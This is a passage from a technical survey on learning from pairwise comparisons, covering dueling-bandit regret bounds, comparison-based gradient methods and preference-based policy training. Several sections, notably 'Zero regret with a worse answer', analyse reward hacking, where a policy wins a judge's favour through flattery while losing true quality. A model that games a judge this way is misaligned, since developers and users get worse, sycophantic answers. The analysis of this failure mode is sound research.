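After 214 comparisons between C and each rival, the margin of error is 0.23. A's lead over C now exceeds that margin, so A replaces C. B's lead over C is only 0.12, so that match is still undecided. A then needs 761 comparisons to eliminate B.

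| Match | Comparisons | Regret per comparison | Total regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C against A | 214 | 0.231 | 49 |
| C against B | 214 | 0.354 | 76 |
| A against B | 761 | 0.122 | 93 |
| A against A | 8,811 | 0 | 0 |

The total regret is 218, while choosing both answers at random every round would give about 2,360. In a run ten times as long, the algorithm would need slightly more evidence before each decision, and the regret would rise only to about 262.

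The general bound follows the same arithmetic. A match between options that are $\Delta$ apart takes on the order of $\log T/\Delta^2$ comparisons. Each comparison costs on the order of $\Delta$, so the match costs about $\log T/\Delta$. An improved version of the algorithm also drops any option that was trailing the old candidate when a new one takes over, and it plays on the order of $K$ matches. With $\Delta$ as the gap between the two best options, the expected regret is therefore at most of order

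$$\frac{K}{\Delta}\log T.$$

Yue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Small gaps in quality make the better option harder to identify. If B's quality were 0.9, telling it apart from A would take about 18,300 comparisons, more than the whole run contains, although choosing B by mistake would add very little regret.

Low regret and few comparisons are different goals. Yue and colleagues point out that a tournament may use many comparisons to decide which of two bad and nearly equal options is better. Each of those comparisons adds regret because both options are bad, so a method designed to find the winner efficiently can still have very high regret.

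### Using ordinary bandit algorithms

Ailon and colleagues show how to solve the dueling bandit problem with an ordinary bandit algorithm, which is designed for numerical payoffs. One of their methods, Doubler, works in phases that double in length. In each duel, the bandit algorithm chooses one option and counts a win for it as a payoff of 1 and a loss as 0. Doubler draws the opposing option at random from those the algorithm chose in the previous phase.

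This works because the pool of rivals stays fixed during a phase. Ailon and colleagues assume a linear link function, so an option of quality $\mu(y)$ compared with rivals of average quality $\bar\mu$ wins with probability $(1 + \mu(y) - \bar\mu)/2$. The option with the highest quality therefore has the highest average payoff. Doubler's regret is of order $\log^2 T$ when the ordinary algorithm's regret is of order $\log T$. Another method, MultiSBM, runs a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each option and removes the extra logarithmic factor. For long runs, its regret matches that of a standard algorithm that receives the payoffs directly.

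In their simulations with six options, the method with the lowest regret in every setting they tried was one for which they had no proof. It ran two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other, with each choosing one of the two options to be compared.

These results support the first part of premise 4. With a small set of options, a one-bit verdict is nearly as useful as a numerical payoff. But Doubler also shows that the two kinds of feedback are close, since an option's win rate against a fixed pool of rivals is itself a score. Unlike a reward model's score, it comes from verdicts on the option itself, so the algorithm has no generalization error to exploit.

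### Searching a continuous space

A search engine or a language model has adjustable parameters instead of a short list of versions. Yue and Joachims proposed dueling bandit gradient descent for this case. The algorithm keeps a current setting $w$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random direction $u$.
2. Compare $w$ with the nearby setting $w + \delta u$.
3. If the nearby setting wins, move $w$ by $\gamma u$. Otherwise, leave $w$ where it is.

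The algorithm never estimates the quality of any setting. Zhang and Ying use the same idea when they compare a policy with a slightly altered copy.

The proof assumes that the link function is smooth and that quality is a concave function of the parameters, so any local maximum is also global. The exploration distance $\delta$ involves a trade-off. If it is small, the two settings being compared are almost equally good, and a judgment between them gives little information about which direction improves quality. This contributes regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\delta$. If it is large, the algorithm keeps testing settings far from the current one, which contributes regret of order $\delta T$. Setting $\delta$ in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ makes both terms of order $T^{3/4}$.

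In simulations with 50 parameters, Yue and Joachims compared the algorithm with a version that received the exact probability of winning instead of the outcome of a single comparison. The two performed very similarly, which is further evidence that one-bit feedback isn't a severe handicap. Average regret on the five test functions ranged from 0.30 to 0.76 with the best exploration distance they tried for each, while a random setting of the parameters had an average regret of about 1.

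The bound also grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Under an extra convexity assumption, it is $2T^{3/4}\sqrt{10RdL}$, where $R$ is the radius of the search space and $L$ limits how fast win probabilities change. With $R = L = 1$ and ten parameters, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 takes 1.6 billion comparisons. With a billion parameters, it takes about $10^{25}$. These are worst-case figures, and real problems may be much easier, but the bound is not evidence that training a large network this way is practical.

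Stronger assumptions give better rates. Kumagai (2017), in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ when quality is smooth and strongly concave, meaning that its slope changes gradually and it curves downward everywhere by at least some minimum amount. This rate is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor.

In *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that quality stays the same from round to round. An adversary picks a different loss function for every round before the run begins, and the algorithm has to do almost as well as the best fixed setting in hindsight. Their method compares $w + \delta u$ with $w - \delta u$, uses the result to roughly estimate the loss function's slope, and passes that estimate to an ordinary gradient method. The link function's slope at zero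 must be known and nonzero. They measure regret by the average loss at the two settings compared, not by a win probability.

The table below describes losses in terms of quality, so a convex loss appears as concave quality. It omits logarithmic factors for the continuous cases. The last column shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to cut the bound on average regret to a tenth.

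| Assumption about quality | Regret after $T$ rounds | Increase in comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $K$ options, smallest gap $\Delta$ | $(K/\Delta)\log T$ | Slightly over 10 times |
| Fixed and concave | $T^{3/4}$ | 10,000 times |
| Fixed, strongly concave and smooth | $\sqrt{T}$ | About 100 times |
| Changing and concave | $T^{3/4}$ | 10,000 times |
| Changing, and either strongly concave or smooth | $T^{2/3}$ | About 1,000 times |
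| Changing, strongly concave and smooth | $\sqrt{T}$ | About 100 times |

In Lu and colleagues' setting, "adversarial" describes how the losses change. Apart from noise, each judgment still reflects that round's true losses. The regret rates therefore do not protect against a judge with the wrong preferences.

### Zero regret with a worse answer

All these bounds measure regret against the quality that generates the pairwise judgments. If that differs from the quality developers want, an algorithm can have no regret and still choose badly.

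In the earlier example, A and B have true qualities of 1 and 0.5. If B flatters the user and the judge adds a 1-point bonus for flattery, the judge values B at 1.5 and A at 1, so it prefers B with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. The table shows how far the two choices in each pair fall short of the best answer, on average.

| Choices in a round | Shortfall by the judge's measure | Shortfall in true quality |
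| --- | --- | --- |
| A and A | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B and B | 0 | 0.5 |

A perfect learner settles on B. From then on, it incurs no regret under the judge's preferences but loses 0.5 points of true quality every round.

Over 10,000 rounds, Interleaved Filter would compare A with B about 707 times and then choose B for both sides. It would lose about 4,800 points of true quality in total, while choosing at random would lose 2,500. A tighter regret bound would not reduce this loss, because it only guarantees that the algorithm settles on the judge's favorite sooner, and an algorithm that settled on B sooner would lose even more.

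Reward hacking occurs in this example even though there is no reward model, no fitting error, no unfamiliar output and no shortage of verdicts. Premise 4 holds completely. The failure occurs because premise 5, that what the judge prefers is what developers want, is false.

More comparisons can't reveal the problem, because an unbiased judge would give the same pattern of verdicts if B's true quality were 1.5. An algorithm that receives only verdicts can't distinguish the two situations, so it can't choose A in one and B in the other. To do that, it would need information from outside the comparisons, such as a check on whether B's claims are true.

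Yue and Joachims tested their algorithm on web search data. They had no live users, so they simulated the pairwise judgments using a standard numerical measure of ranking quality, the kind of proxy their method was meant to replace. The algorithm improved that measure, but it was still optimizing a proxy even though it received the feedback as comparisons.

### When some of the verdicts are wrong

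Another line of research measures regret by true quality and lets an adversary corrupt some of the feedback. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced this model for ordinary bandits, with click fraud and fake reviews as examples. It gives an algorithm whose performance declines in proportion to the total corruption $C$, and proves that any algorithm that performs optimally on clean data must suffer such a decline.

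Similar results hold for duels, where $C$ is the number of verdicts that the adversary flips. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, list the earlier bounds. The best one for $K$ options comes from *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022), in which corruption adds only a term proportional to $C$ to the regret. Di and colleagues study options described by $d$ features and prove a bound of order

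$$d\sqrt{T} + dC,$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the link function. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Their algorithm gives less weight to verdicts on pairs whose quality difference it is still very unsure about, since a flipped verdict there would do the most damage. If nobody knows $C$, developers have to choose in advance how many flips the algorithm should tolerate. If the true number is higher, the only remaining guarantee is that regret grows no faster than $T$, which is true of any algorithm.

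A constant bias eventually exceeds any fixed tolerance, so raising an algorithm's tolerance for flipped verdicts delays a wrong choice but doesn't prevent it. A should beat B 62% of the time on true quality, but the flattered judge picks A only 38% of the time. An adversary would have to flip about 24% of all verdicts on this pair to have the same effect. Suppose an algorithm can tolerate 1,000 flips, so it keeps comparing A with B until B's lead is too large for 1,000 flips to explain. That happens after about 8,200 comparisons, when the bias has changed about 2,000 verdicts. The algorithm then settles on B, even though A is better.

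The direction of the errors matters more than their number. If an otherwise unbiased judge flips 10% of verdicts at random, A's win rate against B falls from 62% to 60%. The algorithm needs about 56% more comparisons but still finds A, even though the number of wrong verdicts grows with the length of the run. Bounds based on $C$ must allow for the worst case, in which every flip favors the same wrong answer. A judge that consistently prefers flattering answers comes close to that case.

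Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, use a model that fits flattery more closely. Instead of flipping verdicts, they add an error $c_t$ to the quality difference on which the judge bases the choice:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\mu(a) - \mu(b) + c_t(a,b)\big).$$

In the flattery example, $c_t$ is always 1 point in B's favor. Cheng and colleagues assume that errors shrink over time, because people learn what they like as they use a system. They limit the size of $c_t$ to a constant times $t^{\rho-1}$, where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The regret in true quality is then at least of order

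$$d\max\{\sqrt{T},\, T^{\rho}\},$$

even for an algorithm that knows $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the limit on the error falls to 1% of its starting value after 10,000 rounds, and the bound is no worse than it would be without any bias. With $\rho = 1$, the limit never falls, and regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Cheng and colleagues' proof formalizes the argument about indistinguishable judges. The adversary chooses errors that cancel the difference between two possible truths, so the feedback looks the same in both and any algorithm must do badly in at least one. They also give a method that takes smaller learning steps when $\rho$ is larger and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when quality is strongly concave.

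Cheng and colleagues show that dueling bandit gradient descent can tolerate more unknown corruption if developers increase its exploration distance, but this increases its regret when the feedback is clean. At the usual exploration distance, regret grows more slowly than $T$ as long as the total corruption stays below order $T^{3/4}$.

Whether biases fade is an empirical question. People may come to notice flaws in an answer that impressed them at first. A language-model judge with fixed weights and instructions doesn't learn from its mistakes, so its bias doesn't tend to shrink in this way. The bias may even grow during training if the policy finds more flattering answers than it started with.

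### Large output spaces bring the model back

The bound for $K$ options is useless for a language model if each possible answer counts as a separate option. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers to a single prompt. An algorithm can compare only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to use verdicts on some answers to draw conclusions about others.

Contextual dueling bandits do this by fitting a model of quality. The context $x$ corresponds to the prompt. Di and colleagues assume that the true reward of an answer $y$ is $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a vector of known features and $\theta$ is a vector of unknown weights. The algorithm fits $\theta$ to all the verdicts so far by maximum likelihood. With a logistic link function, this is the same kind of fit that produces a reward model in RLHF, except that the model is a weighted sum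 of features instead of a neural network. The algorithm then picks the pair of answers with the highest total, which is their combined estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about how their rewards differ.

So premise 2, that a direct method contains no fitted scorer, is false for these algorithms. Unlike standard RLHF, they refit the scorer after every verdict and choose comparisons that would correct it, as Asghari and colleagues' method does.

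The guarantee also requires that some weighting of the features match the true reward. Otherwise, Di and colleagues' bound doesn't apply, and the algorithm may keep choosing an answer that it scores too highly. Even with the right features, the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The better of two very unequal answers wins almost every time, so the verdicts reveal little about the size of the gap. If rewards can differ by up to 6 points, the general bound is about 400 times as large as with a link function of slope 1. A version designed for the logistic link removes this exponential growth from the main term, but not from the term for corrupted verdicts.

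*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) extends this setup to late verdicts as well as corrupted ones. Di and colleagues also cite recent work that replaces the linear reward with a neural network, which makes the scorer even more like an RLHF reward model.

Dueling bandit gradient descent doesn't fit a reward model because it searches over parameters instead of answers. For a language model, it would compare settings of the network's weights and use each result to choose the next setting. But the proof of its regret bound requires quality to be a concave function of the weights, which is generally false for neural networks.

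## Optimizing a function from comparisons alone

Dueling bandit gradient descent bases each step on a single comparison. Later methods combine many comparisons to estimate which way the hidden function changes fastest, and need far fewer comparisons in total. For smooth convex functions, reliable comparisons are almost as useful as exact function values, which supports premise 4 in theory. These methods use only the order of the values, so a proxy that exaggerates differences can't mislead them if the comparisons are reliable, but one that ranks outputs wrongly still can.

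Research on this problem usually minimizes, so in what follows $f$ is a loss and lower values are better.

### What one comparison reveals

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists the slope of $f$ in each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase. If an optimizer moves a small distance $r$ from $x$ along a unit vector $z$, the value changes by approximately

$$f(x + rz) - f(x) \approx r\, z\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

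The product $z\cdot\nabla f(x)$ is the slope of $f$ along $z$. Comparing the two points gives only the sign of the change in $f$, which for small $r$ is the sign of the slope. Estimating the change from the slope gives an error of at most $Lr^2/2$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes, so the two signs agree whenever the slope is steeper than $Lr/2$.

Take $f(x,y) = x^2 + 4y^2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where its value is 5. The gradient there is $(2,8)$, and its direction is about $(0.24, 0.97)$. An optimizer that knows none of this can compare $(1,1)$ with points 0.01 away:

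| Direction $z$ | Value at the new point | Sign | Sign times $z$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 5.020 | + | (1, 0) |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 5.071 | + | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 1) | 5.080 | + | (0, 1) |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 5.043 | + | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The four opposite directions all lead to lower values, so multiplying them by their signs gives the same four vectors. The average of the last column is $(0.25, 0.60)$, which scales to the unit vector $(0.38, 0.92)$, 8.5 degrees from the true direction. With sixteen evenly spaced directions, the estimate is $(0.20, 0.98)$, less than 3 degrees off.

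This works because of a symmetry. Every direction has a mirror image on the other side of the gradient, and both get the same sign. Their sideways parts cancel in the average, while their uphill parts add up. For random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(z\cdot\nabla f)\, z\big] = c_d\,\frac{\nabla f}{\|\nabla f\|}, \qquad c_d \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt d}.$$

The average contains the gradient's direction but not its length. Tripling $f$ would triple the gradient and leave every sign in the table unchanged.

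Some methods take a step after each comparison instead of averaging many first. The simplest one in *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023) compares two points on opposite sides of the current one along a random line and steps toward the better one. A single step may be nearly sideways, but over many steps the sideways parts tend to cancel.

### Choosing the comparisons

Averaging over random directions uses more comparisons than necessary. With 1,000 parameters, it takes about 160,000 to estimate the gradient's direction to within 0.1, and a hundred times as many for each further decimal place. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* that choosing the comparisons well reduces the number needed to the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, for $d$ parameters and error $\varepsilon$, and that no method can do better.

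*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) uses a routine of this kind. It finds the sign of the slope in each parameter, runs a tournament to find a parameter with close to the steepest slope, and then estimates the ratio of every other slope to that one by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In the example, $y$ has the steepest slope. The slope along $(1, -b)$ is $2 - 8b$, which is positive only if $b$ is below 0.25, the ratio being estimated. Starting from the range −2 to 2, the routine tries $b = 0$, $b = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, which narrows the ratio to between 0 and 0.5. After six comparisons in total, the estimate is the midpoint of that range, 0.25, which happens to be exactly right.

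Each further comparison halves the uncertainty about one ratio. For 1,000 parameters, the routine needs about 14,000 comparisons to reach an error of 0.1 and about 17,000 to reach 0.01.

Checking a proposed gradient direction takes even fewer comparisons. Tao and colleagues give a randomized test of whether the proposed direction is within a set distance of the true one or at least twice that far away. The test uses about 3,500 comparisons, regardless of the number of parameters, and is correct with probability at least two-thirds.

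### When few parameters matter

An optimizer can avoid even the linear dependence on $d$ if most slopes are close to zero. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, make this assumption in their algorithm, SCOBO. It borrows from one-bit compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal with few large entries from measurements that record only a sign. Here the signal is the gradient. Each iteration has three steps:

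1. Draw $m$ random unit vectors $z_i$ and compare $x$ with each $x + rz_i$. Set $y_i = 1$ if the new point has the higher value and $y_i = -1$ otherwise.
2. Find the vector $g$ that maximizes $\sum_i y_i\, z_i\cdot g$, subject to $\|g\|_2 \le 1$ and $\|g\|_1 \le \sqrt{s}$.
3. Move a distance $\alpha$ in the direction $-g$.

Without the limit on $\|g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g$, step 2 would return the average from the earlier example, scaled to length one. The limit favors vectors with few large entries, because this sum is $\sqrt{s}$ for a unit vector with $s$ equal-sized nonzero entries. With the limit, the number of comparisons per iteration grows with $s\log(2d/s)$, which is about 990, ignoring constants, for a million parameters of which 100 matter.

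Step 3 is called normalized descent. Ordinary gradient descent takes shorter steps as the slope flattens, but an optimizer that can't measure the gradient's length can't do this. With a fixed $\alpha$, it eventually steps back and forth across the minimum. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value, Cai and colleagues make $\alpha$ proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the total number of comparisons grows as $s\,\varepsilon^{-3/2}$. They also propose a line search, which keeps lengthening the step as long as comparisons favor the longer one.

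Sign-based descent starts with far more information than comparisons provide. In *signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018), each machine in a cluster computes a full gradient estimate and sends only the sign of each entry, which reduces the data the machines exchange. At $(1,1)$ the gradient $(2,8)$ becomes $(1,1)$, so the step is diagonal, 31 degrees from the direction of steepest descent. A gradient computation yields $d$ signs, whereas a comparison yields only one. Sign-based descent also needs a loss that a computer can differentiate, which a judge's hidden preferences don't provide.

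Both approaches discard sizes, which can help when some of the sizes are badly wrong. In *signProx*, Xu and Kamilov (2018) reconstructed an image from noisy updates. Their sign-based method converged faster when the noise affected about a tenth of each update's entries than when it affected all of them. The ordinary method, which keeps the sizes, converged equally slowly in both cases because a few very noisy entries can dominate an update.

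### How many comparisons the optimum takes

Suppose $f$ is convex, its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, and the search starts within a distance $R$ of the minimum. The difficulty of getting within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value depends on $A = LR^2/\varepsilon$. In the example, $L = 8$ and $R^2 = 2$, so $A = 1{,}600$ when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The table leaves out logarithms, and its last column also ignores constants.

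| Method | Queries | With $d = 1{,}000$ and $A = 10{,}000$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalized descent | $dA$ | 10 million |
| Cutting planes | $d^2$ | 1 million |
| Richtárik and Mahran's method | $d\sqrt{A}$ | 100,000 |
| Best method with exact function values | $d\sqrt{A}$ | 100,000 |

A cutting-plane method keeps a region that contains the minimum, estimates the gradient's direction at the region's center, and discards the uphill part. In $d$ dimensions, it needs about $d$ cuts, and each cut takes about $d$ comparisons.

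Richtárik and Mahran's bound is the best possible up to logarithmic factors when $A$ lies between 32 and $d^2$. Two function values determine the result of one comparison, so a comparison method that needed far fewer queries could be turned into an exact-value method that needed fewer than the known minimum. For this class of functions, receiving one bit per query instead of a full number increases the number of queries needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

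The usual way to get from $A$ to $\sqrt{A}$ is to accelerate gradient descent with carefully sized steps, which depend on the gradient's length. Lobanov, Gasnikov and Krasnov (2024), in *Acceleration Exists!*, had already accelerated a comparison method, but only for strongly convex functions, and their analysis treats each line search as exact. Richtárik and Mahran remove both restrictions. Each iteration estimates the gradient's direction and then performs two searches:

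- The line search finds the lowest point along the downhill ray. From $(1,1)$ in the example, that point is 1.08 away, at about $(0.74, -0.05)$, and the value drops from 5 to 0.55.
- The plane search finds the lowest point in a plane through the starting point. One side of the plane follows the displacement so far, and the other follows the running sum of all the gradient directions found so far.

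With only two parameters, the plane in the second iteration is the whole space, so the search ends there, but with thousands of parameters the plane covers only a tiny part of the space.

The plane search speeds up progress because it ends at the function's lowest point in the plane, where the slope within the plane is zero. The next gradient is therefore perpendicular to the running sum, so after $K$ iterations the sum has length $\sqrt{K}$ rather than up to $K$. Richtárik and Mahran combine this with the drop that each line search guarantees to show that $K$ iterations with exact searches bring the value within $2LR^2/K^2$ of the minimum. For $A = 10{,}000$, that means 142 iterations. The version that uses only comparisons runs for 1,000 to allow for errors in the estimated directions and the searches.

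These results make the first part of premise 4, that comparisons suffice to reach the optimum, look strong for convex functions. It is less clear whether the method is practical. With a billion parameters and $A = 100$, $d\sqrt{A}$ is ten billion. The proven minimum is about 1.2 million, which is 8,192 times smaller, so the theory leaves a wide range. The method also needs $L$, $R$ and $\varepsilon$ in advance, and at $A = 100$ the plane search must be accurate to about $5\times10^{-23}LR^2$, a difference in quality too small for any person or language model to rank reliably.

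### What noise does to the count

The guarantee still holds under random errors if each answer is correct with at least a known probability $p$ above one half, whatever the earlier answers were. The optimizer then repeats every comparison and takes the majority answer. In a run of 100,000 comparisons, making each one 51 times at $p = 0.9$, or 807 times at $p = 0.6$, is enough to keep the chance of any wrong majority to at most 1%.

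Richtárik and Mahran point out two situations in which this fails. A judge may give the same wrong answer every time, which repetition can't fix. Or its chance of being right may fall toward one half as the options become more alike, as the Bradley–Terry model implies. In the example, a step of 0.01 straight downhill lowers the loss by 0.08, and a Bradley–Terry judge would prefer the new point only 52% of the time. An optimizer would need about 3,200 repeats to be 99% sure of the answer, and a hundred times as many for a step a tenth as long.

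Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) show in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* that, with fading reliability, estimating the gradient takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ comparisons instead of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ if the function is less smooth. They also prove that no comparison method can improve on these rates. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lower figure is a billion before constants, though their $\varepsilon$ measures the error in a gradient of win probabilities, not in a direction of length one. To find the minimum itself, the method that Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022) give in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons for smooth convex functions and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for strongly convex ones, when the link function is roughly straight near zero, like the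 logistic curve.

A biased judge violates the condition more seriously. The judge in the earlier flattery example often picks the worse answer in a single comparison, and a majority vote over 807 repeats would pick it almost every time.

### Errors of size and errors of order

Let $h$ be any increasing function, such as cubing. Then $h(f(x)) > h(f(y))$ exactly when $f(x) > f(y)$, so error-free comparisons of $h(f)$ and $f$ give the same answers. By the chain rule, $\nabla h(f(x)) = h'(f(x))\,\nabla f(x)$, so the two gradients point in the same direction wherever $h'$ is positive. Cai and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds for any increasing transformation of a suitable function.

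An optimizer whose steps depend on the gradient's size lacks this protection. From $(1,1)$, ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves to $(0.8, 0.2)$ and lowers $f$ from 5 to 0.8. If the proxy is $f^3$, the gradient is 75 times as long, and the same step size moves it to $(-14, -59)$. Normalized descent takes the same step in both cases.

So a proxy can be wrong about how much better one output is than another while still ranking them correctly (an error of size), or it can rank a worse output above a better one (an error of order).

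Suppose outputs A, B and C have true qualities of 1, 0.6 and 0. A steady policy always gives B. An ambitious policy attempts the harder answer A, succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise gives C. Their average true qualities are 0.6 and 0.4. The table compares an optimizer that maximizes the average proxy score with one that picks the policy whose outputs win more error-free comparisons under the proxy.

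| Proxy scores for A, B, C | Average score, steady | Average score, ambitious | Score optimizer picks | Ambitious policy's win rate | Comparison optimizer picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0.6, 0 (accurate) | 0.6 | 0.4 | Steady | 40% | Steady |
| 10, 0.6, 0 (A stretched) | 0.6 | 4.0 | Ambitious | 40% | Steady |
| 1, 0, 0.6 (B and C swapped) | 0 | 0.76 | Ambitious | 100% | Ambitious |

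The stretched proxy misleads only the score optimizer, while the swapped proxy misleads both optimizers. Nothing in the swapped proxy's comparisons would stop the comparison optimizer from continuing to optimize for the wrong ranking.

Ignoring size is a disadvantage when the sizes are accurate. If A really were worth 10, the ambitious policy would average 4.0, and the comparison optimizer would still choose the steady one.

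Chen and colleagues prove that this loss of information can hide even the direction of improvement. In a version of their example, two prompts are equally common. One change to a policy raises quality by 3 on the first prompt and lowers it by 1 on the second, so average quality rises. Another change raises quality by 1 on the first prompt and lowers it by 3 on the second, so average quality falls. Each change gets one win and one loss in error-free comparisons, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish the two.

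Noisy verdicts can reveal the size of a gap, because a Bradley–Terry judge is more consistent when the gap is larger. If each change is a tenth as big, the judge prefers the first one 52.5% of the time on average and the second 47.5%. But this means errors in size can affect the result again. A Bradley–Terry judge with accurate scores would prefer the ambitious policy's output to the steady one's 45% of the time. With the stretched scores it would do so 61% of the time, and the comparison optimizer would pick the ambitious policy too. Protection against errors in size therefore depends on the judge being equally reliable for small and large gaps, or on majority votes that remove the noise from each comparison.

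Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ results show that ranking errors alone can cause overoptimization. Best-of-$n$ sampling depends only on how the proxy ranks the answers, so applying an increasing transformation to the scores would not change its choices.

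## Training policies with comparison queries

Premise 4 requires that comparisons alone can lead to the best policy and that developers can collect enough of them. Two algorithms by Zhang and Ying train a policy on live judgments without fitting a reward model, and in small simulations the resulting policies outperformed one trained against a reward model. Both algorithms provably reach a policy that no small change would improve much, but the proofs require far more judgments than anyone could collect for a large language model. Another algorithm, ComPO, has improved language models with billions of parameters, but its comparisons don't come from a judge.

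Training a policy with comparisons is harder than optimizing the functions in the previous section, because a judge compares outputs, not policies. Outputs are sampled randomly from each policy, so the better of two policies often produces the worse output. An algorithm therefore needs many verdicts to learn which policy is better, and under some conditions most verdicts favor the worse policy, no matter how many are collected.

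### Estimating a gradient from verdicts

Zhang and Ying's earlier algorithm is the zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG). Zeroth-order methods estimate a function's slope from its values at nearby points. For a policy with $d$ parameters $\theta$, each update has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length one, and make a perturbed copy of the policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$.
2. Sample $N$ pairs of outputs, each with one output from the current policy and one from the copy.
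3. Show each pair to $M$ judges and record the share $p_n$ that prefers the copy's output.
4. Convert each share into a difference in quality with the inverse link function, $\sigma^{-1}(p_n)$, and average the $N$ differences.
5. Multiply the average by $(d/\mu)\,v$ to estimate the gradient, and move the parameters a small distance along it.

With the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma^{-1}(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$. Suppose 73 of 100 judges prefer the copy's output in one pair and 38 prefer it in another. The estimated reward differences are 1.0 and −0.5, so the copy's estimated advantage averages 0.25 and the policy moves toward the copy. A unanimous panel would imply an infinite difference, so the algorithm limits the shares to a range slightly narrower than 0 to 1.

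ZPG satisfies premise 2, that a direct method contains no fitted scorer. It estimates differences in quality only between outputs that judges have just compared, and it discards the estimates after each update. No network predicts scores for other outputs, so there are no generalization errors for the policy to exploit. However, the method assumes that scores exist and that the link function is known.

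Let $V$ be the policy's average quality, with each output worth between 0 and $H$. After $T$ updates, the expected squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen update is at most of order

$$d\left(\frac HT + d\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + H\sqrt{\frac dN}\right).$$

The terms in brackets are the errors from too few updates, too few judges per pair and too few pairs. To reach a squared length of $\varepsilon$, ZPG needs on the order of $d^8H^3/\varepsilon^5$ judgments, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Many of these judgments are needed because step 5 divides by $\mu$, which magnifies any error in the judges' estimated preferences. ZPG can't make the perturbation tiny, as ordinary zeroth-order methods do.

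Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a five-by-five grid where an agent moves for 20 steps and collects rewards. The policy had 100 parameters, one for each of the four possible moves in each of the 25 squares. In 40% of moves, the agent went in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Zhang and Ying compared ZPG with DPO, online DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that they used with a learned reward model.

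| Method | Average return |
| --- | --- |
| ZPG | 1.94 ± 0.09 |
| PPO with a reward model | 1.80 ± 0.09 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 ± 0.09 |
| DPO | −4.13 ± 0.09 |

DPO's poor result is weak evidence about language models because its formula assumes that an action fully determines what happens next, which is true when a model adds a word to a text but not on this grid. The comparison with PPO is more relevant, but ZPG's lead is small. PPO's reward model was also trained only on outputs from a randomly initialized policy, while ZPG got fresh judgments at every update. As with online DPO, the experiment changed both the freshness of the judgments and the use of a reward model.

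ZPG also used 1,000 updates, with 1,000 pairs per update and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, for a total of one billion judgments to train 100 parameters. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that needing so many queries may limit the method's practicality, and suggest using AI feedback instead of human feedback.

### Keeping only the sign

If the real link function differs from the assumed one, step 4 gets the size of the difference wrong, though usually not its sign. Zhang and Ying's later algorithm, Sign-SZPO, uses only the sign. The judge compares a batch of $D$ outputs from the current policy with a batch of $D$ from the perturbed copy and picks the batch that is better on average. The algorithm repeats this $N$ times and takes a majority vote. If the copy wins, the algorithm moves the parameters toward it by a fixed multiple of $v$. Otherwise, it moves them the same distance in the opposite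 direction.

As the previous section showed, comparisons can favor the policy with the lower average quality. In a slightly adapted version of Zhang and Ying's example, a steady policy always produces outputs worth 1. A risky policy produces outputs worth 5 in 16% of cases, 2 in 20% and 0 in the remaining 64%, for an average of 1.2. A judge who always picks the better of two outputs chooses the risky policy's output only 36% of the time, and more votes make the wrong result more certain. If the judge compares batches of 100 outputs instead, the random variation mostly averages out and the risky policy wins about 86% of the time.

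Zhang and Ying define a distinguishability limit to measure this problem. Let $\varsigma(x) = \sigma(x) - \tfrac12$, and let $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ be the average qualities of batches from a better policy $\pi_1$ and a worse policy $\pi_0$. The limit $\varepsilon_D^*$ is the smallest gap such that, for all policies at least that far apart in average quality,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varsigma(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\varsigma\!\left(\frac{V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_0)}{2}\right).$$

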